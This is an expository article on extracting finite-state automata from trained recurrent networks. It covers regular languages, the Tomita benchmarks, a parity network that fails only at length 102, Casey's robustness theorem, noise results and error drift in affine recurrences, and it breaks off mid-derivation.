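# Why automaton extraction fails on recurrent networks that only approximate a regular language

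## Regular languages, recurrent networks and automaton extraction

Automaton extraction is the recovery of a finite-state machine from a trained recurrent neural network. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. If a network is trained to accept or reject strings, and a machine with a few states could do the same, the network may have learned to work like that machine. An extractor is a procedure that tries to recover the machine from the network. This is useful because people can inspect and verify a five-state diagram, which they cannot do with several thousand weights.

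Neural networks and automata theory both began with the networks of idealised neurons that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943. In 1967 Minsky showed how to build a recurrent network to simulate any given finite-state machine, as Forcada (2002) recounts in *Neural Networks*. The construction needs one unit for each pair of state and input symbol, plus units for the output. Training on examples may not lead a network to such a solution. A trained network can correctly label every string of the lengths it was trained on without holding the finite set of states that the task requires.

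### Finite automata and the parity machine

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives one next state for each state and symbol. To classify a string, the DFA begins in the start state, makes one transition per symbol, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

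Parity is the standard small example. The language contains every string of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, and its DFA has two states, E (even so far) and O (odd so far). E is the start state and the only accepting state. The symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the symbol 1 switches it. On the string 10110, the machine starts in E, passes through O, O, E, O and O, and rejects because the string has three 1s. Even after a million symbols, the machine is in exactly one of the two states, and it stores only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

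Two states are enough for parity because a machine can treat all prefixes with an odd number of 1s alike, and likewise all those with an even number. For example, appending the same string to 1 and 10110 always gives two strings with the same label. The empty continuation is enough to separate 1 from 11, because 11 is in the language and 1 is not. In general, two prefixes $w$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ when, for every continuation $z$, the string $wz$ is in $L$ if and only if $vz$ is. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, sets out the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The minimal DFA, the smallest one for the language, then has one state per class.

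If some continuation separates two prefixes, a correct DFA must send them to different states, because from a shared state it would accept both extended strings or reject both. So every correct DFA has at least as many states as there are classes. That many states are also enough. Adding the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes gives two equivalent prefixes, so the classes themselves can serve as states, with one well-defined next class for each symbol. Any other correct DFA of that size is the same machine with its states renamed.

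Prefixes with the same label can belong to different classes. In the language of strings that never contain 000, the empty prefix, 0 and 00 are all accepted, but they need three different states. Appending 0 takes 00 out of the language but not the other two, and appending 00 takes 0 out of the language but not the empty prefix. Once 000 has occurred, no continuation can bring the string back into the language, so all such prefixes share a fourth state, the rejecting sink, which the automaton never leaves. A network that learns this language has to keep 0 and 00 apart in its hidden state, although its output for both is the same.

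### The Tomita languages

Most tests of extractors use seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that Tomita published in 1982. Their minimal DFAs are known, so researchers can check an extracted machine against them.

| Language | Strings it contains | States in the minimal DFA | Sink among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | only 1s, or empty | 2 | yes |
| Tomita 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | yes |
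| Tomita 3 | no odd run of 0s directly after an odd run of 1s | 5 | yes |
| Tomita 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | yes |
| Tomita 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | no |
| Tomita 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | no |
| Tomita 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any block possibly empty | 5 | yes |

The sizes in the table count the sink, but published figures vary. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) leaves it out and gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives five states for the largest automaton, including the sink. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of three to six, which fits neither count. Including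 the sink is the better convention here because a DFA needs a next state for every symbol, and a network that has just read 000 must also be in some hidden state.

The definition of Tomita 3 also varies. Weiss and colleagues use a stricter definition than the table's, which excludes any string with an odd run of 0s anywhere after an odd run of 1s. It therefore excludes 100110, which the table's version contains. The minimal DFA has five states under both definitions.

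The Tomita languages differ widely in how many strings they contain. Of the 1,024 strings of length 10, Tomita 1 contains one and Tomita 5 contains 512. Wang and colleagues include the balance between strings inside and outside a language in their measure of its complexity, and found that extraction worked less well on most network types as complexity rose.

### The recurrent update

A recurrent network has the same outline as a DFA. It starts from a fixed hidden state $h_0$ and, for each symbol $x_t$, computes

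$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The update $f$ corresponds to the transition function, and the readout $g$, which turns the hidden state into accept or reject, corresponds to the set of accepting states. But the hidden states are vectors of real numbers rather than members of a finite list. As Weiss and colleagues point out, a trained network is therefore a deterministic machine that may have infinitely many states.

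A network with a single hidden number $h$ can compute parity. It starts with $h_0 = 1$, multiplies $h$ by $-1$ when it reads a 1, leaves $h$ unchanged when it reads a 0, and accepts if $h$ is positive. It visits only two hidden states, $1$ and $-1$, which correspond to E and O. If the multiplier is $-0.99$ instead, the sign of $h$ is still right after every string in exact arithmetic, so the network labels strings as the two-state machine does. But each 1 now takes it to a new hidden state. Instead of returning to $1$, $h$ is 0.9801 after two 1s and about 0.9606 after four.

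Networks used in practice differ in the form of $f$:

- The Elman network computes $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Vx_t + b)$. It applies the same matrix $W$ at every step, the symbol shifts the sum, and the tanh function squeezes each unit into the range from −1 to 1.
- The second-order network multiplies each hidden unit by each input unit before summing. With one input unit per symbol, every symbol has a weight matrix of its own, much as every symbol in a DFA has its own column of transitions.
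- The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) add gates, which are multipliers that depend on both the symbol and the previous hidden state and that control how much of the old state survives the step.
- Modern linear recurrences, which include state-space models such as Mamba and the family known as linear attention, have no nonlinear function between one hidden state and the next. Their general form is $H_t = H_{t-1}A(x_t) + B(x_t)$, where the hidden state $H$ is often a matrix.

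The linear form is used for its speed. As Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *M²RNN*, two successive updates amount to a single update of the same kind, so hardware can combine the steps of a long string in parallel, which a tanh between the steps would prevent. Designers usually restrict the matrix $A$ as well. According to *StateFlow* (2026), it is a multiple of the identity matrix in Mamba-2 and a multiple of the identity plus a low-rank matrix in Gated DeltaNet. These restrictions affect what a network can represent. The toy parity network works by multiplying by a negative number, and a linear recurrence whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches its characteristic directions) cannot flip the sign this way. Mishra and colleagues cite a proof that state-space models of this type cannot solve parity, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) likewise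 treats negative eigenvalues as important for tracking states.

The stability of hidden states depends more on whether the recurrence is affine or state-dependent. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, call a recurrence affine when, for a given symbol, it multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The symbol then changes a small error in the hidden state in the same way, whatever the hidden state is. In a state-dependent recurrence, the change varies with the hidden state. Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs are state-dependent, while state-space models and linear attention are affine. An update with a gate is still affine if the gate depends only on the symbol.

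### Two kinds of extractor

Clustering methods extract an automaton from a network's hidden states. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure in which one runs the network on many strings, records the hidden state after every symbol, and divides the recorded vectors into regions. One then treats each region as an automaton state, links the regions by the transitions that occurred, and reduces the result to a minimal DFA. The regions may come from a regular grid or from an algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres. Two vectors in one region can move to different regions on the same symbol, so the procedure also needs a rule for choosing the transition. Merrill and Tsilivis, who ran k-means with 20 clusters as a baseline, used a majority vote to decide both the transitions and whether a region accepts. The method assumes that training has gathered the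 hidden states into well-separated regions that match the states of some DFA.

Query learning works from the labels, usually with the L* algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. The learner keeps a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, and fills each cell by running the network on the combined string. Rows with identical entries count as one state, which is the prefix equivalence from above, checked on finitely many continuations. For parity, the empty continuation is enough. The network accepts the empty prefix and rejects 1, which makes two states. The prefixes 0 and 11 match the empty prefix and 10 matches 1, so the learner can propose the two-state DFA. The next step is to determine whether the DFA and the network agree on every string. If they don't, the learner needs a counterexample, a string on which they disagree, to add a new column. No practical method is known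 for determining this in general, so Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples instead. They compare the proposed DFA with a second automaton, built from a coarse partition of the hidden states, and run the network on strings where the two conflict. Each conflict either yields a counterexample or shows where the partition is too coarse.

### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted automaton can match the network or the target language, which is the regular language that supplied the training labels. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) defines fidelity as the share of test examples on which the extracted rules agree with the network, and accuracy as the share on which they agree with the correct answer. The two figures are equal if the network makes no mistakes on the test set, but on any example it gets wrong, the rules cannot agree with both the network and the correct answer.

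Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings but still accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. An extracted automaton can't be both faithful to the network and accurate about the target language on that string.

Whether to judge an extracted automaton by accuracy or fidelity depends on the purpose. In a 1992 study by Giles and colleagues, summarised by Forcada, the extracted automata often generalised better than the networks they came from. This is good for someone who wants a correct automaton, but it is a flaw in a description of the network, since the two must disagree on some strings. Zhou therefore recommends judging by fidelity and ignoring accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. Fidelity still depends on which strings are tested. For example, an automaton that rejects everything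 agrees with a perfect Tomita 1 network on 1,023 of the 1,024 strings of length 10, a fidelity of 99.9%.

Both kinds of extractor failed on the email network. K-means returned an automaton that rejects every string, and query learning ran out of time. There may have been no small automaton to find. Describing the field as of 2000, Forcada noted that trained networks generally behave stably only on strings up to some length. On longer strings, hidden states may drift from one automaton state towards another, merge, or diverge. Alternatively, a usable automaton may have existed, but the extractors missed it because the regions were poorly chosen or the search was too short. Most extraction methods can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they rely on the assumption that the network behaves as a finite-state machine and provide no way to test it.

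## Agreement up to a length and agreement at every length

Two languages agree up to length $n$ if every string of $n$ symbols or fewer is in both or in neither. A network agrees with its target language up to length $n$ if the language it accepts does. Agreement up to length $n$ places no constraint on strings of length $n+1$. Suppose we change a regular language over 0 and 1 only by removing the strings of length $n+1$ that are in it and adding those that are not. The new language is still regular, because only finitely many strings were added or removed. By Minsky's construction, some recurrent network accepts it. So for every target and every $n$, there is a network that is right on all strings up to length $n$ and wrong on all strings one symbol longer.

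Agreement up to a finite length can prove agreement at every length if the number of states has a known limit. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, proved that two DFAs with at most $c$ states each, if they accept different languages, disagree on some string of length at most $2c-2$. Parity needs two states, so if a network were known to work like some DFA with at most two states, agreement with parity up to length 2 would prove that it computes parity at every length. Without such a limit, no length is enough. Chen and colleagues note that this holds even for the finite languages, because a learner that has seen all labels up to some length can't rule out that a longer string belongs to the language. The number of states in a trained network is usually unknown and can be far larger than the number in the target's minimal DFA.

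### A parity network that fails at length 102

Consider a network that carries a single number $h$ and follows these rules:

- $h$ starts at 1.
- The symbol 1 replaces $h$ with $-h$.
- The symbol 0 adds 0.01 to $h$, but $h$ never leaves the range from −1 to 1.
- The network accepts if $h$ is above 0.

The network differs from the exact one-number parity network only in how it handles the symbol 0, which should leave $h$ unchanged but pushes it slightly upwards. Let $e$ be the distance between $h$ and its correct value, 1 or −1. The symbol 1 flips the signs of both $h$ and its correct value, so $e$ stays the same. A 0 read after an odd number of 1s moves $h$ away from −1 and raises $e$ by 0.01. A 0 read after an even number of 1s moves $h$ back towards 1 and lowers $e$ by 0.01, unless $e$ is already zero.

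The network can err in two ways. After an odd number of 1s, it errs if $h$ is above 0, which means $e$ has reached 1.01. This takes at least one 1 to enter the odd state and 101 zeros in it, so at least 102 symbols. After an even number of 1s, it errs if $h$ is 0 or below, which means $e$ has reached 1. This takes 100 zeros in the odd state, a 1 before them and a 1 after them, so again at least 102 symbols. The network therefore computes parity correctly on every string up to length 101.

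| String | Length | Final $h$ | Network | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 100 zeros | 101 | 0 | rejects | rejects |
| 1, then 101 zeros | 102 | 0.01 | accepts | rejects |
| 1, then 100 zeros, then 1 | 102 | 0 | rejects | accepts |
| 1, then 200 zeros | 201 | 1 | accepts | rejects |

The two errors at length 102 in the table are the only ones among about $5 \times 10^{30}$ strings of that length. In the last row, $h$ has returned to its starting value, so the network retains no information about the 1. Random testing is a poor way to find the fault even on much longer strings, because zeros in the even state reverse the effect of zeros in the odd state. Treating $e$ as a random walk gives a rough estimate of one or two errors per thousand random strings of length 1,000.

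In exact arithmetic, the network is a finite-state machine whose minimal DFA has 201 states, where parity needs 2. The value $h$ can be any of the 201 values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a 1 followed by enough zeros reaches each of them. No two of these values are equivalent. If one is above 0 and the other is not, the network labels them differently. If neither is above 0, reading zeros brings the larger one above 0 first. If both are above 0, reading a 1 makes them negative, and zeros then separate them in the same way. Agreement with parity up to length 101 rules out every other machine with up to 51 states, by the bound of Chen and colleagues, so it does not rule out this one.

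A clustering extractor can easily miss this. Among strings of up to 60 symbols, those with an odd number of 1s have at most 59 zeros and leave $h$ between −1 and −0.41, while those with an even number of 1s leave it between 0.42 and 1. If k-means starts with one centre in each group, the boundary halfway between the centres always falls in the gap between the groups, so the two groups become the two automaton states. In the recorded transitions, a 0 always keeps $h$ in the same group and a 1 always moves it to the other, so the extractor returns the minimal DFA for parity.

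That DFA matches the language at every length, but it matches the network only up to length 101. The recorded vectors do contain a warning sign, because the lower group widens with string length, from 0.29 for strings of up to 30 symbols to 0.59 for strings of up to 60. But the usual procedure discards a group's width once it has assigned the group to a state. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tino, Horne and colleagues, describes how an extractor can likewise recover the correct automaton from a trained network that generalises poorly to long strings.

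### Infinitely many states and finite precision

Without the cap, zeros read in the even state push $h$ above 1, and $h$ can grow without limit. The shortest misclassified strings are still the same two of length 102. The capped and uncapped networks first disagree at length 103, on the string consisting of a 0, a 1 and then 101 zeros. In the capped network, the opening 0 leaves $h$ unchanged and $h$ ends at 0.01, while in the uncapped network $h$ goes from 1.01 to −1.01 and ends at 0.

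No finite automaton matches the uncapped network. After $n$ zeros, $h$ is $1 + 0.01n$. If a 1 and then $k$ more zeros follow, the final value is

$$-(1 + 0.01n) + 0.01k,$$

which is above 0 exactly when $k$ is greater than $100 + n$. Now compare a prefix of $m$ zeros with a longer prefix of $n$ zeros. The continuation made of a 1 and $101 + m$ zeros leads to acceptance after the shorter prefix and to rejection after the longer one. So every number of opening zeros is in an equivalence class of its own. There are infinitely many classes, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the language is not regular. In effect the network counts its opening zeros, which a finite automaton cannot do. An extractor that is limited to strings of up to 102 symbols has no way of telling this network from the one with 201 states, if it works from labels alone.

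Real computers store numbers with finite precision, so every network they run is a finite automaton, but that automaton may be too large for anybody to extract or read. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the uncapped $h$ stops growing at 262,144, where adding 0.01 rounds back to the same number, but it passes through more than 20 million values on the way. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) states as a proposition that a recurrent network with $D$ hidden numbers of $k$ bits each can be represented by an automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. For a network with one 32-bit number, this gives up to about 4.3 billion states, and the $2c-2$ bound then requires agreement up to a length of about 8.6 billion. With 100 such numbers, the limit is $2^{3200}$ states.

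The type of arithmetic can also determine which automaton a network is equivalent to. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces conflicting results in the literature to differences in arithmetic. Some researchers assumed exact arithmetic and proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, while others assumed finite precision and proved that they can simulate only finite automata. The paper examines diagonal state-space models, which multiply each hidden number by its own factor. These models were already known to fail on parity when no factor is negative, and this holds in floating-point arithmetic. But if the same model stores its values as unsigned integers, it can count modulo any even number, including 2, which is enough to compute parity. A claim about a network's language is therefore incomplete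 unless it specifies how the network rounds and handles overflow.

### Replacing the rule for 0

A small change to the parity network makes it correct at every length. The rule for 1 stays the same, and the new rule for 0 is

$$h \to \tanh(2h) + 0.01.$$

The unwanted 0.01 is still there. Without it, repeated zeros would bring $h$ to rest at about 0.96 or −0.96, the two stable solutions of $h = \tanh(2h)$. Near these points the curve is nearly flat. Its slope is about 0.17, so a small error in $h$ shrinks to about 17% of its size with each 0. The network adds 0.01 again at every step, but what remains of the earlier additions keeps shrinking, and the total approaches

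$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.17 + 0.17^2 + \dots) \approx 0.012.$$

The offset thus shifts the original points by about 0.012, to 0.969 and −0.945. When a 1 is followed by a run of zeros, $h$ goes from −1 to −0.954, −0.947 and −0.946, and then settles at −0.945. Under the old rule, $h$ had passed 0 by the 101st zero.

To prove that no string causes an error, let the upper region, for "even so far", be the interval from 0.9 to 1, and let the lower region, for "odd so far", be the interval from −1 to −0.9. The start value 1 lies in the upper region. The symbol 1 exchanges the two regions. The symbol 0 sends the upper region into the interval from 0.956 to 0.975 and the lower region into the interval from −0.955 to −0.936, so $h$ stays in the same region. Since $h$ starts in the correct region and each further symbol sends it to the correct region, it is in the correct region after a string of any length.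 The network still visits many different values of $h$, but the differences within a region don't matter, because all the values in it lead to the same sequence of regions.

The repair fails if the offset is above about 0.27 instead of 0.01, because the lower stable point disappears and a long run of zeros moves $h$ from the odd side to the even side as before. The repair also corrects errors only when the network reads a 0. The rule for 1 keeps an error at its full size, so if each 1 added a small error in the same direction relative to the correct value, the errors would accumulate over a long run of 1s. Using $-\tanh(2h)$ for the symbol 1 fixes this. The network then labels every string correctly even if something moves $h$ by up to 0.25 after each update, with regions that run from 0.44 to 1.3 and from −1.3 to −0.44.

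### Casey's condition

The argument from regions works for any DFA. Forcada gives the conditions in full, in a definition modelled on a theorem of Casey's:

- Each automaton state has a region of hidden states, and no two regions overlap.
- The initial hidden state lies in the region of the start state.
- For every state and symbol, the update sends the whole region of that state into the region of the next state.
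- The readout accepts everywhere in the regions of accepting states and rejects everywhere in the others.

A network that meets these conditions is correct at every length, by the same step-by-step argument as for parity. Some hidden states may lie outside every region, as long as the network never reaches them.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved the converse, which matters more for extraction. Any recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that the computation survives small errors, must organise its state space in this way, with regions that correspond to the states of the minimal DFA. As Tino and colleagues explain, Casey represented the rounding errors of a digital computer by replacing the exact path of the hidden state with every path that stays within a small distance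 of it at each step. The regions must then have a nonempty interior, which leaves room for small errors in the hidden state.

The capped parity network does not meet this requirement. It matches its 201-state machine exactly, but each state corresponds to a single value of $h$, with no margin for error. An extra error of 0.001 per step would move $h$ from one value to the next in ten steps. The network cannot meet the requirement for the two-state machine either. The parity DFA has a loop on 0 in its odd state, and Casey proved that a loop requires an attractor, a set that draws in nearby hidden states when the network reads the symbol repeatedly. In the capped network, the only attractor for the symbol 0 is $h = 1$, on the even side. The tanh rule adds one on the odd side, at −0.945.

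Tino and colleagues trained a network with two recurrent units on a three-state machine and fed it one symbol repeatedly. If the symbol kept the machine in one state, the network's hidden state converged to a fixed point inside the region for that state. If the symbol made the machine alternate between two states, the hidden state converged to an alternation between two points, one in each state's region. They also found an attracting orbit of five points in a network with three recurrent units trained on a machine with a cycle of five states.

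Casey's theorem also explains when clustering should succeed. Tino and colleagues report that it makes extraction with a regular grid consistent, because finitely many grid cells are always enough to cover the regions without mixing them. But the theorem assumes that the network performs the computation robustly at every length, which correct labels on all the training and test strings do not guarantee.

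Later work has tried to turn regions of this kind into certificates for particular networks. Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, uses a forward-invariant set, which the hidden state never leaves once it is inside, and on which the output stays a safe margin away from the decision boundary. In that framework, a language can have a certificate only if its DFA has an absorbing accepting state, which no symbol leads out of. Bugaud reports success in 350 out of 350 cases across 42 languages of this type and in at most 7% of cases for 12 others. Modular counting languages, including parity, cannot have such a certificate because their networks must be able to leave the accepting region. This does not contradict the tanh example, whose certificate consists of two regions that the symbol 1 swaps.

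### A correction to one proof

Casey's 1996 article also contains a corollary in the other direction, that a noisy recurrent network of finite dimension can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof was wrong. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, identified the error as its claim that a compact set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interior. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample, because there are infinitely many of them, none overlap, and all lie between 0 and 1. The claim would hold if every set had to contain a ball of some fixed size, but a set with nonempty interior can be arbitrarily small.

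Maass and Orponen also objected that the proof borrowed from an earlier one that assumed the language was regular, which was what it had to prove. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey (1998) accepts that the proof was technically incorrect and explains that the corollary relied on the proof of the main theorem, which was more general than the theorem as stated. The correction restates the theorem in a sufficiently general form and proves the corollary again, so the result stands. The error did not affect the theorem about regions.

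### Arbitrarily small noise

Maass and Orponen proved a more general version, in which the network may sometimes give the wrong answer. In their model, the hidden states form a bounded set, and random noise moves the hidden state after each update. The network recognises a language with reliability $\rho$ if it accepts every string in the language with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \rho$ and every other string with probability at most $\tfrac12 - \rho$. Any language recognised with reliability above zero must be regular, however small the noise, provided that the noise distribution satisfies a mild continuity condition.

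In the noisy network, each prefix leads to a probability distribution over hidden states instead of a single hidden state, and the proof compares these distributions. If the distributions for two prefixes are close enough, they must lead to the same label on every continuation, because further symbols and noise cannot move them apart, and the required gap of $2\rho$ between accepting and rejecting is too large for a small difference to change the label. Noise also smooths the distributions, and on a bounded set only finitely many smooth distributions can differ from each other by more than a fixed amount. So there are finitely many classes of prefixes, as a regular language requires. The theorem does not cover the uncapped parity network because its hidden state is unbounded.

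Adding noise does not correct a faulty network. In the capped parity network, a 1 followed by 100 zeros leaves $h$ at exactly 0, and a little noise then makes the label nearly random. Such a network does not reliably recognise any language, so the theorem does not guarantee an automaton for it. Where the theorem does apply, it gives an upper bound on the number of states that depends on the dimension and diameter of the state space and on the noise distribution. The automaton may still be large, or may recognise a language other than the target.

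### Bounded and unbounded noise

Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language there is some $\eta$ above zero and a recurrent network that still recognises the language without errors, as long as the noise never moves a unit by more than $\eta$ per step. The parity network that uses tanh for both symbols is an example, with $\eta = 0.25$. Each update brings the hidden state far enough into the correct region that the noise cannot push it out, so the effect of the noise does not build up, however long the string is.

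Gaussian noise has no such limit. Most of its values are small, but a value of any size has some probability. Suppose that noise moves a parity network into the wrong region with probability $p$ at each step. Nothing in the later input reveals that this has happened, so the network continues from the wrong state. After $n$ steps its answer is right if the number of such jumps is even, which has probability

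$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1 - 2p)^n.$$

When $p$ is one in a million, the reliability is about 0.57 after a million symbols, and it approaches one half as $n$ grows. No fixed reliability above one half holds at every length, however small $p$ is.

Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks cannot recognise most regular languages under Gaussian noise, or under any noise that can move the network from any state to a large part of the state space. Such a network can recognise a language only if there is some number $r$ such that the last $r$ symbols decide the label of every string of at least that length. Shorter strings can have any labels. The language of strings that end with 0 meets this condition, but the language of strings that begin with 0 does not, although a DFA can recognise it by remembering only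 the first symbol. Rabin had proved a corresponding result in 1963 for automata with random transitions.

The proof shows that the network's starting state has less effect on its output as it reads more symbols. At each step, the network has at least some fixed probability $c$ of moving to a state drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on its current state. So if two copies of the network start in different states and read the same $r$ symbols, their acceptance probabilities differ by at most $(1-c)^r$. Once this is smaller than the required gap between accepting and rejecting, the two copies must give the same label, whatever they read before those $r$ symbols. This rules out parity, because putting a 1 in front of a string always changes its label, however long the string is. The same reasoning rules out all seven Tomita languages, because each has some prefix that takes arbitrarily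 long strings out of the language, such as 000 in Tomita 4 or a single 0 in Tomita 1.

This result has limited practical importance because it concerns reliability at every length, and the length at which a network fails may be extremely large. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 acts on the parity network that uses tanh for both symbols, an error requires at least one step with noise above 0.25, or 25 standard deviations, which has a probability below $10^{-137}$ per step. On a digital computer, rounding errors are bounded as long as the hidden state is bounded, so the favourable theorem applies. But that theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists for each regular language. Training may still produce one like the capped network, which fails even without noise.

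### Saturation as a way to hold states

The tanh network meets Casey's condition because its unit saturates. Tanh is steep near 0 and flat at both ends, so a unit with a large positive or negative input gives nearly the same output even if the input changes somewhat. The steep middle part pushes hidden states apart towards the two ends, and the flat ends remove the errors. Both effects grow with the weight $w$ in the update $h \to \tanh(wh)$:

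| Weight $w$ | Stable points | Share of a small error left after one step | Largest constant offset that preserves both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.82 | 0.019 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 5 | ±0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.61 |

When the weight is above zero but no more than 1, the only stable point is 0, so the unit cannot store which side it started on. A weight of 1.1 is just enough to create two stable states, but an offset of 0.02 at every step would destroy one of them. Tino and colleagues cite a similar lemma by Li for larger networks. Under certain conditions, scaling up the weights creates an attracting point near a corner of the state space, where every unit is close to an extreme value. The point moves towards the corner as the weights grow.

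Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used saturation to build second-order networks that follow a given DFA on strings of every length. They attributed the declining performance of trained networks on long strings to unstable internal representations of the DFA states. Their construction sets all weights and biases to $H$, $-H$, $-H/2$ or 0, for some number $H$. According to Forcada, Omlin and Giles's worst-case analysis requires $H$ to be above 4, and the required value grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of state units. In their experiments with large random DFAs, however, a constant value was enough.

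The number 4 comes from the logistic function, $g(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which these networks use instead of tanh and whose slope is at most 1/4. A unit that feeds back to itself with weight $H$ and bias $-H/2$ has a slope of $H/4$ at its midpoint. It has two stable values only if that slope is above 1, so $H$ must be greater than 4. After rescaling, the update is the same as $h \to \tanh(wh)$ with $w = H/4$, so the parity example with $w = 2$ corresponds to $H = 8$. The logarithmic growth allows for the other units, which are never exactly 0 and whose small contributions add up in a large network.

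Forcada also describes a 1997 result by Šíma that any recurrent network of threshold units, which output only two values, has a stable counterpart made of sigmoid units. Šíma gives conditions under which the counterpart is correct for inputs of any length. Minsky's networks are made of threshold units, so they too have smooth versions that hold their states indefinitely. Elman networks and other networks with saturating units can therefore represent regular languages exactly, and when a trained one fails on long strings, the cause is the weights found in training. Affine recurrences do not saturate, so they cannot shrink an error in some direction without equally shrinking the distance between states in that direction.

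## Drift: small errors that add up

A network rarely learns exactly the update its automaton needs, so each symbol can add a small error to the hidden state. If later updates preserve these errors instead of shrinking them, the errors add up until the readout gives the wrong automaton state. Chung and colleagues proved that an affine recurrence that holds its states exactly cannot shrink errors that lead from one state towards another. They then measured how far beyond the training length trained networks keep track of the state.

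### Why an affine update cannot correct errors

Suppose a network represents each automaton state $g$ by one vector $c_g$. An input sequence $s$ is state-preserving if it returns the automaton to its starting state, whichever state that was. For parity, 0 and 11 are state-preserving. Let $F_s$ be the map from the hidden state before $s$ to the hidden state after it. If the network represents the states exactly, then $F_s(c_g) = c_g$ for every $g$.

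The dangerous errors move the hidden state from one automaton state's vector towards another's. They point along the differences $c_g - c_{g'}$, which span what Chung and colleagues call the symbolic subspace, $U$. With six automaton states and 64 hidden units, $U$ has at most five dimensions. An error orthogonal to $U$ does not change which automaton state's vector is nearest to the hidden state.

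A sequence of affine updates is itself affine, so $F_s(h) = A_s h + b_s$. Since $s$ returns every state's vector to itself, any two states satisfy

$$A_s c_g + b_s = c_g \quad\text{and}\quad A_s c_{g'} + b_s = c_{g'}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $b_s$ and gives $A_s(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$. The matrix $A_s$ therefore leaves every difference between states, and every vector in $U$, unchanged. If the hidden state is $c_g + \delta$, with an error $\delta$ in $U$, it is still $c_g + \delta$ after $s$, so repeating $s$ does not reduce the error.

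With one hidden number, the proof needs only basic algebra. If $h \to ah + b$ leaves both 1 and −1 unchanged, then $a + b = 1$ and $-a + b = -1$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Setting $a = 0.9$ would shrink errors, but it would also pull the two states together at the same rate.

The proof also works whenever a sequence maps each of two states to itself, even if it moves the others. In Tomita 4, the symbol 1 maps the start state and the rejecting sink to themselves, so an affine network cannot correct errors along the line between their vectors while it reads 1s. The language of strings that end with 0 has no such sequence, because each symbol sends both states to the same state. An affine network can recognise this language with a multiplier of zero, which erases all earlier errors.

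Most regular languages are like Tomita 4 in this respect. If two states of a minimal DFA keep leading to different states as it reads a long enough string, some pair of states must repeat, since there are only finitely many pairs. The substring between the two occurrences returns each state in that pair to itself. The only regular languages without such a substring are those in which a fixed number of final symbols decides the label of every long string, which Maass and Sontag found to survive Gaussian noise. For every other regular language, an affine network with one vector per state fails Casey's robustness requirement, because a tiny push towards the other state's vector after each pass through the substring eventually moves the hidden state to that vector.

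A network may also use several vectors for one automaton state. Chung and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by applying it to each state's average vector, provided that no two states have the same average. If there are finitely many vectors and $s$ permutes them, repeating $s$ some number of times returns each vector to itself, so the original proof applies even when two states have the same average.

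In a stacked network, the second layer usually receives a nonlinear function of the first layer's state, so the stack is not affine. But once the first layer's states are fixed, the second layer is affine in its own state, so the argument applies to the states that only the second layer distinguishes.

### Why a tanh update can

The slope of the update $h \to \tanh(2h)$ from the parity example varies, so the update can shrink errors near its two stable points and still expand them midway between those points. An affine map cannot do both because its slope is the same everywhere.

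In higher dimensions, the condition is on the Jacobian of $F_s$, the matrix that describes how the map changes small errors near a given point. If the Jacobian at every $c_g$ shrinks all errors in $U$ by at least some fixed factor, each $c_g$ attracts nearby hidden states. A state-dependent update can meet this condition because its Jacobian varies from point to point, but training still has to find weights that do so.

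### How long the errors take to matter

The theorem does not imply that an affine network fails quickly. Suppose that the trained map differs from an exact one by a small residual, and let $\eta_j$ be the part of that residual in $U$ on pass $j$ through a state-preserving sequence. Each pass keeps the old error and adds a new one, so after $t$ passes the error is

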